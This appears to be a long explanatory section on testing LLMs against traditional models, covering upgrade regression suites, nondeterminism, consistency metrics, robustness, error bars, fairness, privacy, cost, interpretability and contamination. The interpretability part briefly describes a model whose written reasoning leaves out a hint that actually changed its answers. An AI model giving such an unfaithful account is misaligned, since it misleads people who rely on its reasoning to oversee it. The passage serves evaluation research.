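Some failures were hard to notice. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable, because its code turned the error into a normal-looking reply. In other cases, the new model rejected a setting such as temperature, so changing the model name wasn't enough. Only 4.5% of the descriptions of these changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite. Some teams may have run tests without saying so, but many probably replaced the model without measuring the effect.

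### A regression suite for an upgrade

A regression suite is a set of tests that checks whether things that used to work still do. The procedures of Casey and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues suggest a suite like this for the shop's assistant:

1. **Collect cases.** Include common requests, past failures, and rare requests where a mistake would be expensive. Tripathi and colleagues drew 110 questions from real use and sorted them into three levels of difficulty.
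2. **Run both versions.** Give the old and new models the same cases several times, at first changing only the model.
3. **Check the form.** Confirm that the new model accepts the existing settings and that its output parses and matches the schema. Casey and colleagues dropped two models at this stage, but fixed a third by adding examples to the prompt.
4. **Compare the content.** Measure correctness, how often the model says "I don't know", style and response time.
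5. **Read the negative flips.** A person should check whether each one is a real failure or a mistake in the answer key.
6. **Change the prompt if necessary, then run everything again.** A change that fixes one case can break another.

Tests should measure correctness and "I don't know" answers together. In one of Casey and colleagues' experiments, an automatically optimised prompt raised estimated correctness by about 8 points on the company's own questions, but "I don't know" answers rose from 2.1% to 7.5%. The prompt didn't improve correctness on a public test set.

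Repeating step 6 until every test passes can fit the prompt too closely to the suite, so the team should withhold some cases for a final check. The suite also needs enough cases to catch rare failures. If an upgrade breaks one request in 200, a random sample of 110 requests has only about a 42% chance of including one that breaks, so the team should deliberately add rare requests where a failure would be serious.

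The pass mark should allow some negative flips, because every upgrade that Xu and Wu measured had some. The shop could reject any version that gets a refund amount wrong in the suite but accept a few extra awkward greetings. Casey and colleagues' written rule was to drop models that were measurably less correct than the old one, but in practice they also dropped two that they couldn't show to be better. Requiring evidence that a new model is better is reasonable when there are several candidates, but a team with only one available replacement may have to accept a model that is no worse than the old one.

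## Repeatability and robustness: the same question asked again or asked differently

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so a regression suite runs each case several times. Repeatability means getting equivalent results from the same input each time. Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a customer writing "Fri" instead of "Friday".

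Surprisingly, the Software Engineering Institute's respondents associated repeatability more with traditional models than with large language models. Perhaps they meant that people can reasonably demand it from a traditional model. They may also have been thinking of training, since training a classifier twice from different random starting values usually produces two slightly different models.

### Why a classifier usually repeats its answer

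A trained classifier does the same calculation on every input and picks the label with the highest score, without a random draw. Tiny numerical differences can still arise between runs, but they rarely change the label. If a spam filter's threshold is 0.5, a change in the seventh decimal place could flip the label of a message that scores almost exactly 0.5, but not of one that scores 0.93.

An LLM chooses hundreds of tokens in a row, each depending on the ones before, so one different token can change the rest of the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences hardly affected token probabilities near 0 or 1 but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers also varied less, because they contain fewer tokens. At temperature zero, an LLM that only has to write "spam" or "legitimate" should therefore be nearly as repeatable as an ordinary spam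 filter.

### Why an LLM can vary at temperature zero

A large language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the text should therefore be the same each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at this setting. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

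The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A graphics processor does many additions at once, and in some operations it combines the results as its cores finish, so the order varies from run to run. This is a common explanation for the changing order, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the operations an LLM normally uses to generate text don't work this way. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

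The main cause is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides the additions among the cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, two cores each add one pair, which gives $(a+b)+(c+d)$. In a batch of four requests, each core has enough work to handle whole requests, so one core adds the four numbers in turn, as $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two sums may round differently.

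The answer a user gets can depend on how many other people are using the server. *Vosti* (2026) lists other causes of this variation, including how the server splits long prompts and reuses stored calculations. Setting a random seed doesn't prevent it because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random draws.

Different text can still give the same correct answer, as when one run answers "Queens" and another "New York City", which includes Queens. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave different output about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. Correctness changes less often, and *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated runs at temperature zero differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases.

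A much larger figure comes from *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), which used eight multiple-choice tasks. According to the *CoRun* paper, it found a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible outcomes across repeated runs. This probably means choosing the best or worst answer to each question from across the runs, in which case two ordinary runs would differ by much less.

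### What identical output costs

The direct remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. But in a speed test on a smaller model, it increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42, or by 62%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running LLMs, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

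The slowdown can be greater on large models, where Zhao and colleagues measured drops of up to 74% in the text a server produces per second. Their own system, CoRun, instead processes each prompt alone, then keeps the batch the same size while the model writes by filling empty places with padding. CoRun produced 15–324% more text per second than the direct remedy, but it wastes most of its computation when few requests are running. It guarantees identical output only on the same hardware and software.

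The direct remedy also slows other requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs identical output forces every other request in its batch through the slower calculation, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. This may be why people use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification. These modes also don't correct errors, so turning one on may only make a wrong answer repeatable. A team that rents its model usually can't turn one on, so it has to measure the variation instead.

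### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent completes a task with probability $p$ on each independent run, then over $k$ runs

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a model succeeds on 80% of runs and the runs are independent, five runs give a pass@k of 99.97% and a pass^k of 33%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^k matters to a shop whose assistant handles the same refund request from five customers.

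These figures assume that every task has the same chance of success. Two agents with the same accuracy can be very different:

| Agent | One run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B completes every task 80% of the time | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

The shop could give its staff the 20 tasks that agent A can't do. Agent B might fail at any task, so the shop can't pick out tasks for staff in advance, although retrying would help if the shop had a way to detect the failures.

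*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of success on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times. The researchers calculated how often four runs chosen from the six would all be right. A model that got a question right five times out of six, for example, scores 33% on it, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong answer.

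| Model | One run | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is like agent A. Its second and third columns are almost equal, so nearly every question it gets wrong is one it gets wrong every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, is more like agent B.

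The last column is lower because it requires all 16 answers to be correct, across four runs on each of four different questions. Kelly and colleagues emphasise the difference between this column and the chance of at least one right answer among the 16, which is 98.5% or higher for every model. The difference ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points and makes the models look more erratic than they are. A model that always solves three variants and never the fourth counts as able to solve the family but unreliable, even though its result on each variant never changes. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be on easy questions in general.

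### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Agents have more opportunities to vary between runs, because each action affects what they see next. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on every task. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and reading files, and the 26 valid airline tasks from the customer service benchmark τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it.

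To measure outcome consistency, they score each task by the share $s$ of its runs that succeed:

$$\text{consistency on one task} = (2s-1)^2$$

The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four of the five agree, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. With only five runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but will average 0.2, because some tasks will split four to one or five to zero by chance.

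The researchers also measured whether an agent took the same kinds of action on each run, whether the order was the same, and how much its running time and cost varied. Order matters if an auditor has to follow what the agent did, but much less if any route to the right answer is acceptable. The researchers suggest not measuring it for creative work.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. They tended to take similar actions from run to run but in a different order, and their use of resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Another likely reason is that the formula counts failing every time as perfectly consistent, so a weak model can score well.

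### Changes that shouldn't matter

Robustness tests have a longer history with classifiers. The idea is the same for an LLM, but the changes are different:

| Type of change | Classifier | LLM or agent |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Add noise to a photograph, or alter pixels too slightly for people to notice | Reword the request or add typing errors |
| The surroundings | Use photographs from a new camera, or next year's spam | Rename or reorder the fields in a tool's reply |
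| A fault | Remove a value or damage a file | Make a tool time out or return an error |

Changing a few pixels in a photograph of a cat doesn't change the right label. Rewording a question is harder to do safely because it can change the meaning. Faghih and colleagues used models to write the new versions and other models to check that the meaning stayed the same. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97–98% of the pairs they examined.

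Rabanser and colleagues tested all three types of change on agents. They measured robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives 0.75. Because of the cap, chance rises in accuracy don't offset chance falls, so even a perfectly robust agent would average slightly less than 1.

For the first test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" For the second, the software changed the format of the data, so that `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. For the third, it gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout.

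Most models scored close to 1 on robustness to faults and changed formats, but rewording caused large drops for some. The drops were bigger on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, while a GAIA agent that misreads a question can start a completely different search on the open web.

The researchers find it counterintuitive that models cope with real technical failures better than with new wording. The difference in dose may explain much of it. In their published pseudocode, the software retries a faulty call up to three times, and the retries work with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that end in a fault the agent can see is therefore

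$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=0.021$$

or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls would meet such a fault in only about 19% of runs, whereas rewording affects every run. The result shows that these agents survive occasional faults, which is weak evidence of how they would handle a tool that is down for an hour.

### Rewording compared with repeating

A model's answers vary even when the wording stays the same, so rewording a question must produce more variation than repeating it before the difference can be attributed to the wording. Faghih and colleagues compared the two by having four models answer questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings, five times each, at a temperature of 0.7.

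In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question differed in correctness more often when the question was reworded than when it was repeated verbatim. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for variation. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 8B's answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time with the same wording. Compared with repeating one wording five times, using five wordings once each raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A test that repeats one prompt therefore makes a model look more dependable than it will be for users who phrase the same request differently.

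Which model looks better can depend on whether it must succeed on every wording of a question or only one. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average score across wordings on the general knowledge test MMLU. But Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, and 9.3 points behind when one success was enough. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the better model differed between the two standards in 53%.

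The broad ranking of models hardly changed, however, so wording matters most when choosing between models with similar scores. Most of the models tested were also small or old. A team can check how much wording affects its own results without extra model runs, by asking half the questions in two wordings each instead of all of them in one. In this study, that method estimated the average score about as precisely as a normal run on every benchmark except the smallest.

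### Whether better models make reliability tests unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' stated confidence into one reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but the reliability score improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA.

Part of the slow progress comes from how the researchers built the score. Two of its three robustness measures were already near their maximum and had little room to rise, and an agent loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route. They acknowledge that other measures are possible. They also tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each. The agents ran at a temperature of zero, which may make them look more reliable than they are at the settings people use.

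One objection to this approach is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but answer that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

Newer results support the objection more than their trend suggests. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran agents three times on each case, asking them to diagnose the cause of a failure. Agents using the weaker model, Luna, solved 32–36% of cases in some runs but not all. With the stronger model, Sol, that share fell to 7–8%, while the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points. Most of Sol's advantage therefore came from solving cases more consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on easy questions also fit this pattern.

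A more capable model isn't necessarily more consistent. Gemini 4 Neon got all 16 answers right in 85.8% of families, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship. When Carbon reasoned less, its figure fell to 63.1%, although it could still solve nearly every family at least once. A team that tested only whether the models could do the tasks would have missed both differences. Small failure rates also add up, since an agent that completes 99% of tasks will still fail about ten times in 1,000.

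### What repeated runs mean for error bars

Repeating a test makes its score more precise, but how much more depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's expected score on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its expected score on the wider set of similar questions.

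If there are $n$ questions and $m$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{W}{nm} \qquad\qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nm}$$

$W$ is the variance within questions, caused by inconsistent answers to the same question. $B$ is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others. More runs reduce only the part that contains $W$, so the tester needs more questions to reduce the other part.

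Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half the questions and a 50% chance on the rest. Its average is 70%, $W$ is 0.17 and $B$ is 0.04. The approximate 95% margins of error are:

| Test | For these questions | For all such questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one run | ±8.1 points | ±9.0 points |
| 100 questions, ten runs | ±2.6 points | ±4.7 points |
| 1,000 questions, one run | ±2.6 points | ±2.8 points |

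The last two tests both need 1,000 answers, but asking new questions reveals more about the wider set than repeating the same ones. Repeated runs are still needed to find out whether the model is like agent A or agent B.

The usual formula for the margin of error divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on a wider set of questions than the benchmark contains. According to NIST's announcement *New Report*, the same formula gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Two models can differ significantly on those questions but not on the wider set.

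Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each LLM's ability together. These statistical models need more assumptions but often give narrower margins of error. They also separate the variance between repeated answers to the same question from the variance between questions. Across 22 LLMs, scores averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. The LLMs answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty.

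The margin of error for generalized accuracy assumes that a benchmark's questions resemble a random sample from the wider set, and no formula can correct for questions that don't. *Humanity's Last Exam*, for example, contains only questions chosen to make models fail.

The number of runs is also disputed. NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser and co-authors argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a single run can't measure consistency. They are right about agents that act without supervision, but one run may be enough for a rough comparison of two models on thousands of questions.

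When comparing two models, the tester should give both the same questions and analyse the difference between their results on each one, so that variation in difficulty largely cancels out. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, does this. It also groups related questions when calculating the margin of error, as Kelly and colleagues do with their question families, because treating the questions in a group as independent would make the margin too small.

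## Fairness, privacy, speed, interpretability and data: shared names, different tests

Testers check repeatability in the same way for a spam filter and a chat assistant, by running the same input again. Several other properties have one name for both kinds of model, but the usual tests differ:

| Property | Traditional model | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Compare error rates between groups of people | Change only a name or group in the prompt and compare the answers |
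| Privacy | Infer whether a record was in the training data | Try to make the model reproduce its training data |
| Speed and cost | Time per prediction | Time to first token, tokens per second, cost per finished task |
| Interpretability | Measure how much each input matters | Study internal activity, or check whether written reasoning reflects the computation |
| Data distribution | Compare training data with live data | Look for test questions that leaked into the training data |

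These are only conventions. Most of the tests in the middle column also work for an LLM that just has to answer "spam" or "legitimate".

### HELM's seven measures

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes HELM, an early attempt to test language models for many properties together. The researchers, most of them at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored 30 models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They aimed to apply all seven measures to each of 16 core tasks, such as answering questions and summarising news, and managed 98 of the 112 combinations. The evaluation took 17.4 million queries.

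Even within HELM, the similar terms "fairness" and "bias" referred to different measurements. The fairness score was accuracy after changes such as rewriting the question in another dialect. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the bias score counted stereotypical associations and mentions of different groups in the output.

CRFM later released smaller tests under the HELM name. The table shows which of the seven properties count toward the main scores of three of these tests.

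| Property | HELM Lite (2023) | HELM Safety (2024) | HELM Capabilities (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Only as a measure of bias | Yes |
| Calibration | No | No | No |
| Robustness to harmless changes | No | No | No |
| Fairness | No | No | No |
| Bias | No | Yes | No |
| Toxicity | No | Replaced by broader harmfulness scores | No |
| Efficiency | No | No | No |

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tests for bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to choose who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is "I don't know". Two language models score the replies in the other four *HELM Safety* tests.

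Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) dropped calibration in *HELM Lite* because many newer models didn't return token probabilities. They also dropped the robustness and fairness tests because those scores had correlated well with accuracy in 2022.

That is a reasonable argument for leaving the tests out of a ranking, but it doesn't show the gaps are small. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on questions in standard English, and 50%, 60% and 70% on the same questions in another dialect. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet every model is 10 points worse for speakers of that dialect. The 2022 results contained large gaps. OPT, which was the best model at predicting a collection of tweets, needed 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English, about 40% more.

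According to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM's software can still measure efficiency, bias and toxicity. But the official leaderboards have been closed to new evaluations since 1 June 2026 under CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, so HELM no longer offers an up-to-date comparison of models on any of the seven properties.

### Fairness: error rates and swapped names

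Suppose a company uses a classifier to choose job applicants for interview and later finds out which of them were qualified. It can then compare the classifier's errors between two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
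| All applicants selected | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| Precision (share of those selected who are qualified) | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but the classifier selects a much smaller share of group B, and its precision there is lower. A classifier that sometimes selects unqualified people can't have both equal error rates and equal precision when the share of qualified people differs between the groups. The company has to decide which kind of equality matters.

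This test requires knowing each applicant's group and whether they were qualified, but a name-swap test of an LLM requires neither. The tester submits the same CV under two names and compares the answers. Economists developed this method by sending fictitious applications to employers.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models the role of a hiring manager. For each of 6,006 real US job adverts, the researchers wrote four pairs of profiles that were identical except that one name was distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

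GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, although a single model is weak evidence about the 2023 generation.

A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. The table gives both figures for three of the models, with the second calculated from the published counts:

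| Model | Gap in favour of White names | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 points | 2.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B favoured the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and the White name in 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, as positive and negative flips do in an upgrade. Some may reflect the model's sensitivity to any change in the text rather than racial bias. Testing pairs with two White names or two Black names would show how often that happens.

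A gap in percentage points is also hard to interpret without the overall callback rate. In the field experiment that made the method famous, Black names got callbacks about 6.5% of the time, so a gap of 3.2 points meant that White names got about 50% more callbacks. If a model recommends callbacks for 90% of applicants, the same gap is a relative difference of less than 4%.

The form of the question may affect the result as much as the name does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, but the choice between rating applicants and ranking them had effects comparable to those of the names. A name can also suggest social class or age, not only race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision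 Leakage* (2026) therefore recommends caution about what such a test can prove.

Two fairness tests can measure different things and disagree. A model that ignores names passes a test that swaps the names on CVs, but it may still reject qualified people with career breaks, who are more often women. Comparing error rates for men and women among real applicants could reveal this. However, equal error rates don't guarantee that two CVs identical except for the name get the same answer.

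Fairness is harder still to test when the output is a story or advice. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose work included testing LLM products for output that demeans or ignores social groups. No more than two of them used the same public test or dataset. One participant had examined a dataset for measuring gender bias and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. The same person said that a test gives you a number, and you then have to decide "when will this number become problematic?"

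### Privacy: membership and extraction

The standard privacy test for a traditional model is membership inference, or trying to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns their diagnosis. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so the simplest attack flags a record as training data if the model's confidence on it is above a threshold.

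The overall accuracy of such an attack can be misleading. Suppose it flags 10 out of 1,000 training records and 1 out of 1,000 other records. It is right about 1,009 of the 2,000 records, or 50.5%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. But 10 of the 11 records it flags were in the training data. A tester should also report how many training records the attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate.

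An LLM can repeat parts of its training data word for word. Testers also check for this by giving the model the beginning of a training document and seeing whether it continues with the original words. HELM tested for memorised and copyrighted text in this way, separately from its seven main measures.

One attempt per document isn't enough to test for leaks if the model's output varies. If a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a prompt with someone's real phone number, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. This is the same calculation as pass@k, with a leak counted as a success.

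Extraction is usually harder than membership inference, because a model's confidence can reveal that it has seen a record even if it can't recite the record. Recited text also isn't always private. For example, many models can probably reproduce a common software licence, which reveals nothing about a particular person.

Neither test covers a third kind of leak, in which the model reveals private information from the prompt. Lewis and colleagues define privacy as producing outputs that nobody can map to personal information in the inputs. Read literally, this definition covers only leaks from the prompt, so a model could satisfy it and still recite a stranger's address from its training data.

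Privacy tests also seem to be rare. Only one of the 128 answers in the Software Engineering Institute's survey mentioned privacy. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) examined the test code of 11 open-source machine-learning projects. Security and privacy accounted for 2% of testing in computer vision, 0.9% in application platforms and 0.5% in language processing. Eleven projects are a small sample, and test code doesn't include privacy reviews done in other ways.

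### Speed and cost: from one prediction to a finished task

A classifier does about the same amount of work for every input of the same size, so testers can measure the time per prediction and the number of predictions per second. An LLM's reply takes longer the more tokens it contains:

$$\text{total time} \approx \text{time to first token} + \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{tokens per second}}$$

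Two invented models show why one speed figure isn't enough:

| Model | Time to first token | Tokens per second | 100-token reply | 1,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 s | 50 | 2.5 s | 20.5 s |
| B | 5 s | 200 | 5.5 s | 10 s |

Model A is faster for replies of up to 300 tokens, and model B for longer ones. A person in a chat may prefer model A even for long replies, because its text starts appearing sooner. A program that needs the whole reply before it can continue benefits only from a shorter total time. Tokens per second is a poor way to compare models whose tokenisers split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

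Speed also depends on the server's settings, such as whether it guarantees identical output for identical input, and on how many model calls a product makes. A search that needs 33 calls in a row takes over half a minute if each call takes a second.

For an agent, the price per token says little about the cost of getting something done. If the team can detect failures and retry, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, then

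$$\text{cost per finished task} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

An agent that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 4 cents per finished task. One that costs 3 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about 3.3 cents. If a person also has to check every attempt, at a cost of $1, the figures become $2.04 and $1.14. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate in this way doesn't work for an agent that always fails on the same tasks, because retrying those adds cost without finishing them.

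Response time means the same thing for both kinds of model if the tester measures from the request to the complete answer. A classifier doesn't need the other LLM figures. Lewis and colleagues' respondents rated time behaviour, which covers response time and throughput, among the five easiest attributes to test. The researchers grouped "tokens used" with other answers about resource usage, so their counts don't show how many respondents meant resource usage specific to LLMs.

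### Interpretability: inputs, internal activity and written reasons

Interpretability is on the survey's traditional list, perhaps because simple methods exist for models with a modest number of inputs, or features. To measure a feature's importance, a tester can shuffle its values among the test examples and see how much accuracy falls. If a spam filter's accuracy drops from 89% to 80% when the tester shuffles the senders' addresses, but only to 88.5% when they shuffle the times of day, the filter relies much more on the address. The method can underestimate the importance of features that overlap. If the sender's name gives the same information as the address, shuffling only one of them may have little effect.

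A tester can also change parts of an LLM's prompt, but this doesn't show what happens between prompt and answer. Researchers therefore study the numbers the model computes in between. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the text is in French. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can alter the numbers and check whether the output changes as expected.

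Many LLMs also write out their reasoning, and testers can check whether it mentions things that affected the answer. Suppose testers add a misleading hint to 100 questions, and it changes the model's answers to 40 of them. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in only 10 of those cases, it leaves out a real influence in the other 30. Someone who trusted the reasoning in those 30 cases would misunderstand how the model reached its answers.

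The name-swap test could be extended in the same way. When a different name changes a hiring decision, a tester could check whether the model's stated reasons mention the name. Gao and colleagues asked for one-word answers and turned off reasoning in the GPT-5 models, so their results can't show this.

Feature importance and the hint test both change an input and observe the output, but the hint test also compares the result with the model's own explanation. Lewis and colleagues use "explainability" for information that explains an output in human terms, and "interpretability" for transparency and the relationship between inputs and outputs. Written reasoning can easily look like a good explanation without meeting their definition of interpretability. Their respondents rated both explainability and interpretability as relatively unimportant and hard to test. The researchers suggest the field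 may still lack effective tests, which would also help explain why so few people test for either.

### Data: drift and leaked questions

A classifier may get worse because the data it receives have changed since training. To detect this, called drift, a team can sort both sets of data into categories and calculate the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

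Here $p_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the training data and $q_i$ its share in the live data. Suppose newsletters made up 30% of a spam filter's training messages and now make up 50% of the messages it receives. With all other messages as the second category, the index is 0.2 × 0.511 + (−0.2) × (−0.336), or about 0.17. Many teams treat 0.25 as a sign of a large change, but this is only a convention. The index may rise without any loss of accuracy if the filter handles newsletters well. Accuracy may also fall while the index stays at zero, because spammers have changed their wording within each category.

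A team that rents an LLM usually can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the training data. It can still compare this month's requests with last month's, or with its own test set. This is useful because a test set full of refund questions is little help in evaluating an assistant whose customers have started asking about repairs.

When an LLM's training data are unknown, the model may have already seen the test questions, so its score may partly reflect memory. A team training its own classifier can largely prevent this by keeping the test data separate. For example, an LLM that can answer 60% of questions it hasn't seen, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had only a limited understanding of how much such contamination affected HELM's results. They also published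 HELM's prompts and the models' answers, which lets readers check the scoring but makes it easier for the questions to enter later training data.

Six of the 12 practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed were uncomfortable using public benchmarks and datasets under any circumstances. Most of the 12 built their own tests, mainly because public ones didn't fit their products. Private or newly written questions are the best protection, but other people can't easily check a private test, and sending its questions to a provider's model may expose them.

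Looking for leaked test questions is a form of membership inference, the privacy attack that tries to determine whether particular data was used in training. In both uses, unusually low perplexity can be a clue that the model was trained on the text. A privacy tester wants the attack to fail, but someone checking a benchmark wants it to work, because otherwise contamination could go unnoticed. The LLM test of data distribution therefore has more in common with the traditional privacy test than with the traditional test of data distribution.

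### Portability, latent variables and derived requirements

Portability means being able to move a model to different hardware or software without unexpected effects. Openja and colleagues give the example of running a model written in Python inside an Android app. The test is the same for an LLM that a team runs itself, but a team that rents one can move only its prompts and surrounding software.

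In many traditional statistical models, a person defines latent (hidden) variables, such as a customer's general interest in sport, in advance and can examine their values. Researchers who study an LLM's internal activity try, among other things, to find something similar there.

Derived requirements come from the system around the model, such as a rule that every answer must arrive within two seconds. It is strange that the traditional list includes them, because Lewis and colleagues say they also apply to models that someone else has already trained, and a two-second limit is the same test for either kind of model.
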